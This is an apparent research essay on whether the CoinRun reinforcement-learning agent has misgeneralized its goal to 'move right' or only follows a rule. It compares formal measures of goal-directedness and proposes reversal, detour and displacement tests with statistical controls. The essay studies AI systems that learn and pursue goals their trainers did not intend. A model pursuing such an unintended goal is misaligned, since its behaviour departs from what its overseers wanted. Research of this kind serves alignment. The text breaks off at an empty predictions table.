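Even if an experimenter traced the CoinRun agent's circuits and found that it only presses right and reacts to hazards, it would still be unclear whether "move right" is a goal. Langosco and colleagues treat it as one, calling it a directional proxy that the agent learned in place of getting the coin. But if moving right is only a rule for choosing actions, the agent isn't pursuing a wrong goal, and the best-known example of goal misgeneralization may not be an example of it. Their paper includes a formal definition for deciding such cases.

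### Agents and devices

The definition builds on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turns Dennett's view of goals into a calculation. The paper describes any system both as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, and as an agent, which chooses outputs that serve some reward function. (In this sense, "agent" is a conclusion about a policy, not just a name for the program that plays the game.) The preferred description is the one that better predicts the system's behavior, after adjusting for how many alternative descriptions of each kind were available.

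A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive and plays Go without looking ahead. A full list of its weights would be enormous, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. So a network without memory or planning, like the one that plays CoinRun, can still count as an agent.

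Langosco and colleagues write the comparison as two mixtures. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what happens in an episode. The agent mixture averages over reward functions *R* and the device mixture over rules *d*:

*p*_agt(τ) = Σ_*R* *p*(τ | *R*) η_agt(*R*)

*p*_dev(τ) = Σ_*d* *p*(τ | *d*) η_dev(*d*)

The weights η are priors, which measure how plausible each reward function or rule is before anyone sees the behavior. For a rule, *p*(τ | *d*) is the probability that following it produces the trajectory. For a reward function, calculating *p*(τ | *d*) requires a model of how a somewhat imperfect optimizer would behave. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and *p*_agt(τ) is greater than *p*_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there.

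Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that an experimenter steered around a small grid with four balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the method favored the agent description by about 940 to 1. When it traveled along the walls, the method favored the device description. Orseau and colleagues note that the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts this path without assuming that the triangle wants to avoid walls. An agent that only moves right follows a similar rule.

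### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition by generating four types of path in a 20-by-20 gridworld. In the first, the goal stays in its training position and the path leads straight to it. In the second, the goal moves but the path still leads to the old position. In the third, which imitates a policy that has memorized one route, the path wanders at random for 50 steps unless it crosses that route. In the fourth, the path leads to the goal wherever it is.

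The results, with probabilities given as negative natural logarithms so that smaller numbers mean a better fit, were:

| Path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorized route, otherwise random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Path leads to the goal anywhere | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

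The second row represents goal misgeneralization. The difference of 15.9 means that these paths are about 8 million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture.

The check shows that the definition can separate a wrong goal from incompetence. It is less informative about CoinRun, because the group constructed the paths instead of recording them from a trained network, and every path in the second row was the shortest route to one fixed square. The paths also began at random squares, so they approached the old goal from many directions, whereas an ordinary CoinRun agent approaches the end only from the left. Every reward function in the agent mixture rewarded reaching either a fixed square or the goal's current position, so the calculation could not have returned "move right" as a goal.

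The group did not calculate the two mixtures for CoinRun. They say that choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They therefore describe the CoinRun agent as pursuing a goal based on its observed behavior, not on their formal definition.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used a simpler check. They measured how much reward their maze agents would have earned under the suspected substitute goal, which the agents were never trained on. An agent that scores poorly on the true goal but well on the substitute has kept its skills. But in CoinRun, an agent that only moves right would score as well on "reach the end" as one that seeks the end, so this check cannot tell them apart.

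### A corridor calculation

A much smaller example, a corridor of 21 cells with a wall at each end, shows how the definition treats an agent that always goes right. The only actions are left and right. The agent mixture gives equal weight to 21 reward functions, one for each possible goal cell, and an episode ends when the character reaches its goal. A device's action depends only on whether the cell it is facing is open or a wall. With two possible actions in each case, there are four devices, which also have equal weight.

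Each policy takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise does what its goal or rule prescribes. Half of the random actions agree with the prescription anyway, so the policy takes the prescribed action with probability 1 − ε/2. Since ε is unknown, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1, separately for each run. A run of *k* steps that all follow the prescription then has probability

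*I* = ∫₀¹ (1 − ε/2)^*k* dε = 2(1 − 2^−(*k*+1)) / (*k* + 1)

and a run of *k* steps that all go against it has probability

*J* = ∫₀¹ (ε/2)^*k* dε = 2^−*k* / (*k* + 1)

Suppose first that the character starts at the left end, facing right, and goes straight to the right end in 20 steps. Every step matches the prescription "right", so *I* is about 2/21, or 0.095. Only one goal fits, the rightmost cell, because any other goal would have ended the run earlier. The agent mixture is about 0.095/21, or 0.0045. Two of the four devices go right when the way is open, so the device mixture is about 0.095/2, or 0.048. The ratio is 21/2, or 10.5 to 1, in favor of the device description.

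Now suppose that the observer sees two runs, one from each end, and both stop at the middle cell after 10 steps. The goal "middle cell" prescribes every step in both runs. A device does not, because it sees an open cell every time and so prescribes the same action in both runs, which makes it wrong throughout one of them. With *k* = 10, the agent mixture is *I*²/21 and the device mixture is *I* × *J*. Their ratio is

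*I* / (21 *J*) = (2¹¹ − 1) / 21 ≈ 97.5

so the agent description wins by almost 100 to 1.

More runs from left to right would not alter the first result, because each one multiplies both mixtures by practically the same factor. The ratio stays at 10.5 after a thousand runs. A second pair of runs meeting in the middle would raise the agent's lead to about 200,000 to 1, because such runs require opposite actions from a device that sees the same thing. Ordinary CoinRun levels never require this.

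The figure of 10.5 comes entirely from the priors, since half of the devices fit the run but only one goal in 21 does. Dividing each cell into ten would make the same run favor the device by 105 to 1. The calculation supports attributing the run to a device, but how strongly depends on the chosen cell size.

The priors also determine whether moving right can count as a goal. The general definition allows a reward for each step to the right, since Langosco and colleagues let rewards depend on the action and on the situations before and after it. If one adds this reward function to the 21 others with equal weight, two of 22 fit the first run and the odds in favor of the device fall to 5.5 to 1. If it gets half of the total weight, the two descriptions are about equally likely. In the corridor, the reward and the rule "go right when the way is open" prescribe the same action at every step, so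 no number of such runs could change the odds between them.

### Which devices are allowed

The result also depends on what a device can take into account. According to Langosco and colleagues' description, a device in their gridworld sees only the type of cell it is facing in the direction of its last action: empty, wall, start or goal. The devices of Orseau and colleagues also take the last action itself into account. With six types of cell and four possible last actions, they can distinguish 24 situations. (Orseau ran the gridworld calculation for the later paper and may have kept this feature, though the description omits it.)

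In the corridor, a device that knows its last action can follow the rule "keep going the way you are going". It then goes right in the run from the left and left in the run from the right. Of the 16 possible devices, a quarter prescribe every step of both runs, whereas still only one goal in 21 does. The result of the second case reverses:

| Runs observed | Device sees only the cell ahead | Device also knows its last action |
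|---|---|---|
| One run from left end to right end | Device, 10.5 to 1 | Device, 10.5 to 1 |
| Two runs that meet at the middle cell | Agent, 97.5 to 1 | Device, 5.25 to 1 |

"Keep going" does not explain why both runs stop at the same cell. The calculation does not account for this because it scores only the steps the character takes. If the episodes continued and the character stayed near the middle, the device would start to make mistakes.

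For CoinRun, one would have to decide what a device can see in an image. One option is to give equal weight to every possible assignment of actions to images. Almost every image would be new, so the device mixture would give each of the 15 actions a probability of 1/15. Over 100 new images, any sequence of actions would have a probability of about 10^−118. Nearly any reward function that favors going right would give a higher probability to the actions of a policy that only moves right, so even that policy would count as an agent.

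If devices can instead recognize saws, enemies, gaps and ledges, the right-mover's rule is one of fairly few possible rules, and the definition would probably favor the device description. This choice seems more reasonable, since researchers have found features for several of these objects in a CoinRun network. But it requires knowledge of the game that the definition does not supply.

Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing every computable device, with more weight on shorter programs. This seems the least arbitrary choice, but it weakens the distinction between agents and devices. One of the programs is an interpreter that takes any reward function and computes the best actions, so every agent can also be described as a device, with a description longer by a fixed amount. Goal-directed behavior can then favor the agent description by at most a fixed factor, no matter how much of it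 an observer sees.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts behavior without comparing it with rules. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function *U*, they consider every average utility that a policy could attain. For each one, they take the most random policy that attains it. This gives a family of models of how someone pursuing *U* would act, from hopeless to perfect. MEG is the predictive advantage of the best of these models, π*, over guessing uniformly among the available actions:

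MEG_*U*(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ (log π*(action) − log(1 / number of actions)) ]

The sum runs over the decisions in an episode, and the average is over what the observed policy π does.

In the paper's example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 80%. The model's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69.

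For the walk from the left end of the corridor to the right end, with a limit of 20 steps, MEG is 20 × ln 2 ≈ 13.9, again the maximum possible. The score is the same whether the utility is "be at the rightmost cell at the end" or "gain ground to the right". The agents-and-devices calculation classifies the same walk as the behavior of a device. The two measures disagree because MEG compares behavior with random action, and a rule such as "always go right" is very far from random.

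Even the blind policy that Armstrong and colleagues wrote for comparison would score well, though few people would say it has a goal. It switches at random between three ways of moving right. If these make equal progress on open ground, a model of someone trying to make progress would assign each a probability of 1/3, compared with 1/15 under uniform guessing. The score is then ln 5 ≈ 1.6 per step, or about 160 over 100 steps.

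To calculate MEG for a trained CoinRun agent, a researcher would need three things:

- a copy of the game in which to run other policies, which is available
- the agent's policy or a set of its trajectories
- a utility function, or a list of variables on which the utility might depend

The last item raises the same difficulty as the choice of priors. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy scores the maximum with respect to its own actions. They avoid this by letting the researcher leave the actions out of the list. But leaving out the right button does not help with a right-mover, because pressing the button changes the character's position, which is a legitimate variable to include.

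This would also take a lot of computation. MacDermott and colleagues worked with a grid of 4 by 10 cells, where an algorithm can find the best model for each utility function, and they warn that larger problems may be intractable. In CoinRun, one would probably have to train separate networks to approximate agents that pursue the end wall and agents that pursue rightward progress.

With suitable levels, MEG could still help to distinguish these two utilities. Consider a right-mover on open ground, with the end equally often on its left and on its right. It moves toward the end half the time and away from it half the time, so a utility that counts steps toward the end predicts its moves no better than chance and scores zero. The utility for rightward progress keeps its full score. If the end were always on the left, however, the right-mover would get the maximum score for the end utility too,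 because the standard version of MEG treats consistently avoiding something as just as goal-directed as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest attaching a minus sign to distinguish seeking from avoiding.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that might be easier to compute. One version measures how much more likely a policy is to result from optimizing a sparse reward, which only a few situations provide, than from optimizing a dense reward, which is spread over all of them. This comparison seems to suit CoinRun, where reaching the end is a sparse reward and progress to the right is a dense one, but on ordinary levels the same run is optimal for both.

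### What a goal should predict

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah links having a goal to how a system behaves in new circumstances. He compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up each position in a giant table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The first program then still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone. Shah says that only the first looks as if it is trying to win.

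Shah rejects the idea that the second program has the goal of following its table. He says that goals like "the particular policy" or "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not count, but admits that he doesn't know how to draw this line in theory. One commenter suggests excluding goals that depend on how the actions are represented, such as their names.

By this standard, "press the right button" is not a goal, but "be as far right as possible" could be, because it predicts the detours to the left that an agent with that goal would make. An agent that only presses right would not make those detours, so describing it as having this goal adds only a false prediction. The passable-wall test could not distinguish these two policies, so whether Langosco and colleagues' agent has a directional goal is partly an unanswered question about its behavior.

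Another forum post, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reaches a similar position from the opposite direction. Every object perfectly maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the object actually causes and 0 to everything else, so finding a utility function that fits an object is not evidence that it is goal-directed. On this view, goal-directedness depends on whether it is a good idea to model the object as maximizing a utility function.

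*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter criterion, roughly defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. If someone swapped the effects of CoinRun's left and right buttons, a trained network without memory could not notice the swap from a single image. It would keep pressing right and run the wrong way, whether it had learned to seek the end or only to press right. According to a passage quoted in a forum discussion, *discovering agents*, most reinforcement learning agents would pursue a different policy only if someone retrained them, so the training process counts as the agent. This use of "agent" is coherent, but it puts the end-seeker and the right-mover in the same category.

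### Whether the measures describe the agent or the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In their view, such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They ask whether a mouse that runs to cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Each description adds or removes a condition, and there is no general way to tell which is the mouse's real goal. The same problem arises in CoinRun with "reach the end", "reach the furthest accessible point" and "reach the furthest point by going right". The corridor calculation supports their argument, because its odds depended on cell size and on what a device could see.

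Rajcic and Søgaard do not expect better results from looking inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded. This is weak evidence against the kind of internal test that would matter for CoinRun because, as they acknowledge, networks can solve the same task with very different weights. Removing the wall feature from one network and watching which way the agent goes does not require different networks to have similar weights.

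The best reply to their main argument is that the measures do depend on a choice of description, but some choices are better than others. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, agree that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, which includes a principle for deciding what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also suggest that one could select frames by how well they predict or explain. For example, saying that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees "wants" 20 degrees predicts nothing beyond "it always outputs 20", so an observer who selects frames by prediction has no reason to describe it that way.

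The same principle works for CoinRun if researchers fix their predictions before seeing the new levels. When the end wall is on an agent's left, observers can agree on whether it turns left, even if they disagree on whether to call the turn "pursuing a goal". Rajcic and Søgaard allow for this, saying they are open to using the measures as practical tools as long as researchers state the assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

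*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an observer can infer from an agent's observed behavior about how it will behave in new environments, assuming that an internal model of the world guides the agent. A CoinRun network without memory may have no such model, in which case the bounds would not apply to it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Rajcic and Søgaard's critique as one reason for combining behavioral tests with an examination of internal activity. The researchers asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to find its way to a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 cells. Its performance did not change significantly when they mirrored the grids, rotated them or swapped the start and the goal. A policy that had learned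 only a direction would have done much worse on many of these grids. The researchers could also decode the approximate positions of the model and the goal from its internal activity, and its actions were broadly consistent with those positions. Unlike the CoinRun agent, the language model saw the whole grid and received its goal in words.

As with the passable wall, a CoinRun agent that failed on a mirrored level might only lack the skill to move left. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this possibility in its definition of goal-directedness. The definition compares an agent's performance on a task, measured relative to random action, with what the agent could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. To apply this to the goal "go to the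 end wall", one would first have to measure separately how well a CoinRun agent can stop, turn around and travel left over ordinary ground.

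## Tests that would separate the two readings

Nobody appears to have published a CoinRun test in which the end of the level is to the agent's left, or one in which the agent must go left to get further right. The published experiments moved the coin, hid it, or let the agent pass through the end wall, but the end wall always started to the agent's right. This was true even in the example from Armstrong and colleagues, where the agent jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, to the left. An obscure or unpublished run may exist, but the outcomes of the tests described here are predictions.

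Four changes to the game might separate the two readings: mirroring the level, putting the end wall on the agent's left, moving the character mid-episode, and building a dead end that the agent can only leave by first going left. A reversal test is one in which seeking the end and moving right require opposite actions.

The game is easy to change. *Procgen Benchmark* explains how to build the games from source, and the code specific to one game is often shorter than 300 lines. It also describes functions that save and reload the exact state of a game, so an experimenter can start an agent hundreds of times from the same moment. Another function exports internal game data, such as the character's position at every step. Testing takes far fewer steps than training. Even if 1,000 episodes all run to the 1,000-step limit, they total a million steps, which is 0.5% of the number Koch and Langosco's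 group used to train one agent.

### Mirrored levels

The simplest reversal is to reflect a level, so that the character starts at the far right and the end wall is at the far left. Arghal and colleagues did something similar in their grid experiment with a language model. They made 300 grids, ten for each combination of five sizes and six densities of obstacles, and the model attempted each one ten times. They changed every grid in four ways: they reflected it, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes affects the size of the grid, the density of obstacles or the length of the shortest path, so a model that works from the layout should do as well as before.

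The researchers compared each grid with its own altered copy, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a statistical test for paired measurements. Pairing removes the variation between easy and hard grids, which would otherwise hide small effects. They found no significant difference, but that doesn't prove that the model did equally well in every direction.

The same pairing would work for CoinRun, but not all four changes would. Swapping the start and the end of an otherwise unchanged level could make it impossible to finish, because a ledge the character drops off on the way right may be too high to jump back onto. Reflecting the level reverses the direction of every jump and drop but otherwise leaves them the same.

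We would still learn very little from running the trained agent on ordinary mirrored levels. If there is a wall beside the start, mirroring puts it on the character's right, so the opening image looks like the end of a training level without its coin. An end-seeker might stay there because it appears to have arrived, a rightmost-seeker would stay because it cannot get any further right, and a right-mover would press against the wall until time ran out. Moving the start slightly left would not be enough, because on a long level the real end would still be out of view and a memoryless end-seeker would go right by default.

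To avoid both problems, the test has to start the character away from the right-hand wall and close enough to the left end for the end wall to appear in the first image. If the image shows eight tiles on either side of the character, starting five tiles from the end wall would work. An end-seeker would then go left, while a rightmost-seeker and a right-mover would run right to the wall where the mirrored level normally begins.

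It would be useful to run this test both with and without the coin beside the end wall. With the coin there, the agent sees a mirror image of everything that preceded reward in training. An end-seeker would turn left in both versions, while an agent that responds to coins only when they lie beside the end wall might turn left only when the coin is there.

Mirroring could also introduce errors, for example in how enemies move or where the character can stand. To check for them, the experimenter can flip each image back before the network receives it and swap left and right in the network's output. The network is then in effect playing an ordinary level, so it should succeed about as often as usual. If it doesn't, the modified game has a fault.

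Full-length mirrored levels would be more useful with agents that see the whole level. The end wall would be in view from the start, so an end-seeker would have a reason to go left from anywhere. Procgen has a setting that turns off the centered view, although *Procgen Benchmark* warns users that they change it at their own risk. Agents would need fresh training with this setting, and hazards in long levels would be very small in a 64-by-64-pixel image. The results would apply only to these new agents, which could learn something different because the character's position in the image would also indicate its position in the level.

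### An end wall on the left

Mirroring a level changes everything in the image at once. A more selective test changes only the position of the end. The character starts at rest on flat ground in the middle of a level, with the end wall five tiles to its left and open ground to its right. The level has no hazards or coin. The experimenter stops the episode once the character has run two screen widths to the right, before another wall can come into view.

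If the end wall is to the left of the start, a fully capable end-seeker goes left and stays beside the wall, while a rightmost-seeker and a right-mover both run right. The wall has to be in view at the start, because without a visible cue no policy has information about where the end is, and all three would be equally likely to run right.

The cue also has to stay visible when the image is shrunk to the size the network receives. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the maze experiment in which an agent trained on a yellow line chose between a yellow gem and a red line. They noticed that shrinking the image to 64 by 64 pixels made the lines invisible about half of the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time. The agent's apparent preference for yellow could partly have been a failure to see the red line.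 A tall end wall is less likely to vanish than a thin line, but saving the shrunken images and checking them is easy.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured how often agents touch an object by accident. When they made one of the two objects invisible, agents stepped on it in about 20% of episodes on the way to the other, so they counted an agent as fully preferring an object if it reached that object first 80% of the time. The corresponding control in CoinRun is to remove the end wall and count how often the character reaches the place where the wall would have been. On flat ground, a right-mover should almost never get there.

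Episodes can also end with the character at neither place. When Brown and Young gave their maze agents a choice between two objects, they recorded how often each agent reached one, the other or neither within 200 steps. Tests of CoinRun agents should also record dithering in the middle as a separate outcome, because it does not show that the agent seeks the end, and an agent that only moves right would not dither on open ground.

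Counting arrivals could miss a weak pull toward the wall. The action probabilities on the opening image are more sensitive, because they can shift toward the left even if the character still runs right. The measure *D* = ln [*P*(right) / *P*(left)], already suggested for testing edits to the network, would work here too. Suppose an agent has the following probabilities on three versions of the opening image:

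- With no wall in view, it goes right with probability 0.85 and left with probability 0.03, so *D* ≈ 3.34.
- With a short wall on the left, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.05, so *D* ≈ 2.80.
- With the end wall on the left, they are 0.80 and 0.06, so *D* ≈ 2.59.

The end wall lowers the preference for going right by 0.75, but a short wall alone lowers it by 0.55. Only the remaining 0.21 could be specific to the end of the level. Without the short wall for comparison, an experimenter might mistake a general reaction to unfamiliar walls on the left for seeking the end.

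### What a failure to turn left would mean

As with the passable wall, an agent might run away from an end wall on its left only because it lacks practice at going left. Even expert players seldom go that way. In *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018), researchers trained a program to imitate 1,000 episodes of expert CoinRun play from the images, without a record of which buttons the expert pressed. That version of the game had seven actions, but the program did better when it assumed only five. The researchers thought this was probably because the expert rarely used some actions, such as moving left.

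An agent can also fail on a changed level that looks easier to a person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports tests in which agents trained on Atari games for 200 million frames each played simplified variants of the same games. Every agent did significantly worse over the full set of variants, including agents that received objects rather than raw pixels as input. So an agent may fail a reversal test even if the level has no hazards and passing takes only a few presses of the left button.

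A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *k* be the probability that an end-seeker produced by ordinary training would go left to the wall, and let *f* be the probability that a right-mover would get there by accident. If the agent goes left, the odds in favor of an end-seeker over a right-mover change by a factor of

*k* / *f*

and if it does not, they change by a factor of

(1 − *k*) / (1 − *f*)

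With *k* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.01, going left multiplies the odds that the agent seeks the end of the level by 20, while not going left multiplies them by about 0.81. A turn to the left would therefore be strong evidence, but a run to the right would barely change the odds. If *k* were 0.9, a run to the right would reduce them to about a tenth. The main purpose of the controls is to make *k* large, or at least to measure it.

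The easiest control is to include short leftward runs over flat ground, with the end wall two or three tiles away, and gradually add distance and hazards. If an agent goes to the wall from three tiles away but fails when there is a pit in between, it lacks skill. If it runs right even when the wall is two tiles to its left, poor jumping or timing can't be the reason, although the unfamiliar image could be.

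Agents whose goals are known would show whether the test works. An experimenter could train one group on levels that randomly place the end to the left or right of the start, which should produce end-seekers that can go both ways. In the test, these agents should go left and a hand-written right-mover should go right. If the trained end-seekers also go right, the wall is not recognizable in the test images or something else is wrong with the levels. This check does not give the value of *k* for ordinary agents, because they lack the end-seekers' practice at going both ways.

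One could train new agents to move left without linking that practice to the end of the level. They would train on a mix of ordinary levels and levels with a gem placed at random to the left or right of the start, with no end wall in view. Touching the gem would earn the same reward as the coin. These agents would learn to walk and jump to the left but would never see an end wall on that side. If they still ran away from an end wall on their left, an inability to go left would probably not be the reason. The drawback is that they would be different agents from the original ones. Brown and Young found that what an agent learned about one object affected how it valued others, so practice with gems might make agents more inclined to seek objects in general, including walls and coins.

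Another way to measure ability is to retrain copies of the original agent for a short time. One copy would get a reward for going to an end wall on the left, and another for going to a plain post in the same place. If the actor already steers by the end wall, the first copy should need fewer steps to learn its task than the second. But the critic could produce the same result even if the actor had only learned to move right. In the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, the critic already gives high estimates near the end wall, so it would reinforce steps toward the wall. Resetting the critic's own layers in both copies before retraining would remove much of that advantage, but not all, because the critic also shaped the layers it shares with the actor.

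### Moving the character in the middle of an episode

Suppose the experimenter picks up the character halfway through an ordinary level and puts it down near the start. All three policies predict that the agent will run right again and finish the level, because the end and the furthest accessible point are both still to the right, and a right-mover runs right from anywhere. The agent may look persistent, but this behavior would not show that it has a destination.

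Only a displacement past the end of the level would distinguish an agent that seeks the end from one that seeks the rightmost point or simply moves right. The experimenter would place the character at rest a few tiles to the right of the end wall, with open ground ahead. A capable end-seeking agent would turn back to the wall, while the other two would keep going right. This resembles the passable-wall test, except that the character starts without momentum. As in that test, an end-seeking agent may fail to turn back because it is unable to go left.

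If the policy has no memory, displacing the character is equivalent to starting it in a different position. The displacement test therefore adds nothing to the test that places the end on the left, as long as the image and the character's speed are the same in both.

For agents with memory, such as the DeepMind agents that Shah and colleagues trained, what happened before the displacement can affect what they do after it. Three versions of the test would show how:

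- The experimenter moves the character past the wall and leaves the agent's memory as it was.
- The experimenter moves it to the same place but resets the memory to its state at the start of an episode.
- The agent walks through a passable wall by itself.

If the agent turns back more often with its memory intact than after a memory reset, something it remembers is contributing to the turn. To test whether it remembers where the end is, it is better to let the agent walk through the wall and continue for more than a screen's width than to move it suddenly to a place with no wall in view. After a sudden move, nothing in its memory would indicate which way it had been moved, whereas an agent that walked through could remember passing the wall.

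A sudden displacement may also disrupt an agent with memory, because nothing like it happened in training. Moving the character back to the left controls for this, since the agent should then run right under either reading. If it stumbles or freezes instead, the disruption itself affects behavior, and failing to turn back after being moved past the end would be weaker evidence that the agent only moves right.

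### A detour to the left

Reversal tests, which put the end of the level on the left, cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the rightmost point from one that only moves right, because both run right. The two behave differently only in levels where the agent must first go left to get further right.

In a suitable level, the character starts in a pocket between a barrier and a flight of steps. The barrier is two tiles to its right and too high to jump. The steps begin four tiles to its left and lead up to a platform that passes over the character and the barrier. Beyond the barrier, the ground continues for another 15 tiles. The pocket, the steps and the start of the ground beyond all fit into one image. A memoryless agent needs this because it cannot explore the pocket and remember what it found.

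A rightmost-seeker gains about 17 tiles if it takes the steps and at most two if it stays in the pocket, so it should go left first. If the detour takes 20 extra timesteps, the discount of 0.999 per timestep reduces the value of everything beyond the barrier by only about 2%. A right-mover presses and jumps against the barrier until the episode ends. A capable end-seeker also takes the steps if it can see the end wall beyond the barrier. If no end wall is in view, it follows its default behavior, and training does not determine whether that includes detours.

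The level also has to allow a memoryless agent to complete the detour. The agent must press left everywhere in the pocket and right once it is on the upper platform, which is possible because the images in the two places differ. The layout can't require the character to cross the same spot in both directions, because the agent would see nearly the same image each time and could not consistently choose different actions.

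An agent might reach the steps by accident, because it samples its actions. In the simple model of an agent beside a solid wall, an agent that moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.05 spends (0.05 / 0.6)⁵ of its time, or about four millionths, at least five moves from the wall. It would hardly ever get that far in 900 time steps. But Trinh and colleagues found that an agent was often uncertain at the far right wall, and the same could happen at the barrier. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the proportion rises to about 13%, and the agent could wander to the steps without seeking anything.

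The control is a second level that looks as similar as possible but has steps that lead nowhere, for instance because a block closes the gap above the barrier. An agent that wanders, or has a habit of backing away from obstacles, will go to the steps about as often in both levels. A rightmost-seeker that understands the layout will go to them much more often when the steps lead over the barrier. A third level, with the steps on the right, would show whether the agent can climb them. The leftward runs over flat ground are also a control here, because a rightmost-seeker that has never practiced going left could get stuck in the pocket just like a right-mover.

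The detour test checks whether an agent will go out of its way for the thing it is supposed to be seeking, giving up progress toward something else to do so. If it does, it must value that thing to some extent. An agent that picks something up on its way, or goes through a place it would have gone through anyway, may not value it at all. The experimenter can then vary the length of the detour and see when the agent stops taking it. An agent that never takes the detour, even when it is short and within the agent's abilities, probably doesn't value the thing.

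On ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that moves right also approaches the end wall. Putting the wall on the left, with open ground on the right, forces the agent to choose between reaching the wall and moving right. In the pocket, an agent that seeks the rightmost point has to move left a little before it can get further right.

Arghal and colleagues tested their language model with a comparable choice. In some grids, they placed a key that was useless because there was no door to unlock. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. Those moves added steps, which suggests that the key attracted the model, though some wrong moves would have brought it closer to the key by chance. In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of these attempts,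 but doing so added no steps, so a slight bias between equal routes would be enough to explain the result. For the same reason, a CoinRun test with two equally good routes would be a weaker test of a goal than one in which the agent has to give something up.

### How many agents to train

An experimenter could run these tests on a single trained network and get very precise results that apply only to that network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed how misleading this can be by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and evaluating them over more than 10 million episodes. In the first set of experiments, 100 agents learned to go to a yellow line. They were all trained with the same procedure but with different random seeds, which determine a network's initial weights and the levels it trains on.

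When these agents later chose between a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. With a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Yellow on a screen combines red and green, so an agent could learn to detect the yellow line through either color channel. Both channels worked equally well in training, and which one an agent relied on was arbitrary. Another 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line.

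In CoinRun's training levels, the end wall is always on the right, so one seed could produce an agent that steers partly by the wall and another an agent that ignores it and just moves right. Langosco and colleagues found that agents behaved consistently across seeds when the coin was moved, but they might still differ when the end is on the left.

Rare exceptions are also possible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to go to a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Several kinds of behavior occurred in only one agent. For example, only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

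If a proportion *q* of training runs produces a certain kind of agent, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*)

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one agent of a kind that makes up 10% of agents, researchers would need to train 29 agents, which would take about 870 hours of graphics-processor time at about 30 hours each. For a kind that occurs once in 500 runs, they would need about 1,500 agents and about 45,000 hours. Shah and colleagues used ten agents. If all ten ran away from an end wall on their left, up to about 26% of training runs could still produce agents that turn toward it, at 95% confidence.

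A smaller game would make it practical to train more agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cut the time for a training run from about 40 hours to about 40 minutes by using only 5-by-5 mazes and making the objects easier to see. A version of CoinRun with short levels and few kinds of hazard might allow a similar reduction. Agents might also learn something different in such a game, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their simplified maze may have been too uniform for agents to learn anything that generalizes. It would be sensible to measure how much agents vary in the small game, then test a few dozen agents trained on full CoinRun.

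The results should show each agent's skill alongside its preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek plotted how often each agent chose an object against how many steps it took to reach one. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average and a random one about 96, so agents that were merely lost were easy to spot. A similar plot for CoinRun could show how often each agent goes left to the end wall against how well it does on the short leftward runs or on levels with gems. Agents that can go left but run away from the wall would be the best evidence for a right-mover or a rightmost-seeker, and the detour level would help distinguish between those two.

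### Predictions

The predictions below assume that each policy can walk and climb to the left when its goal requires it. An end-seeker or a rightmost-seeker without that ability would behave like the right-mover in every row.

| Test | End-seeker | Rightmost-seeker | Right-mover |
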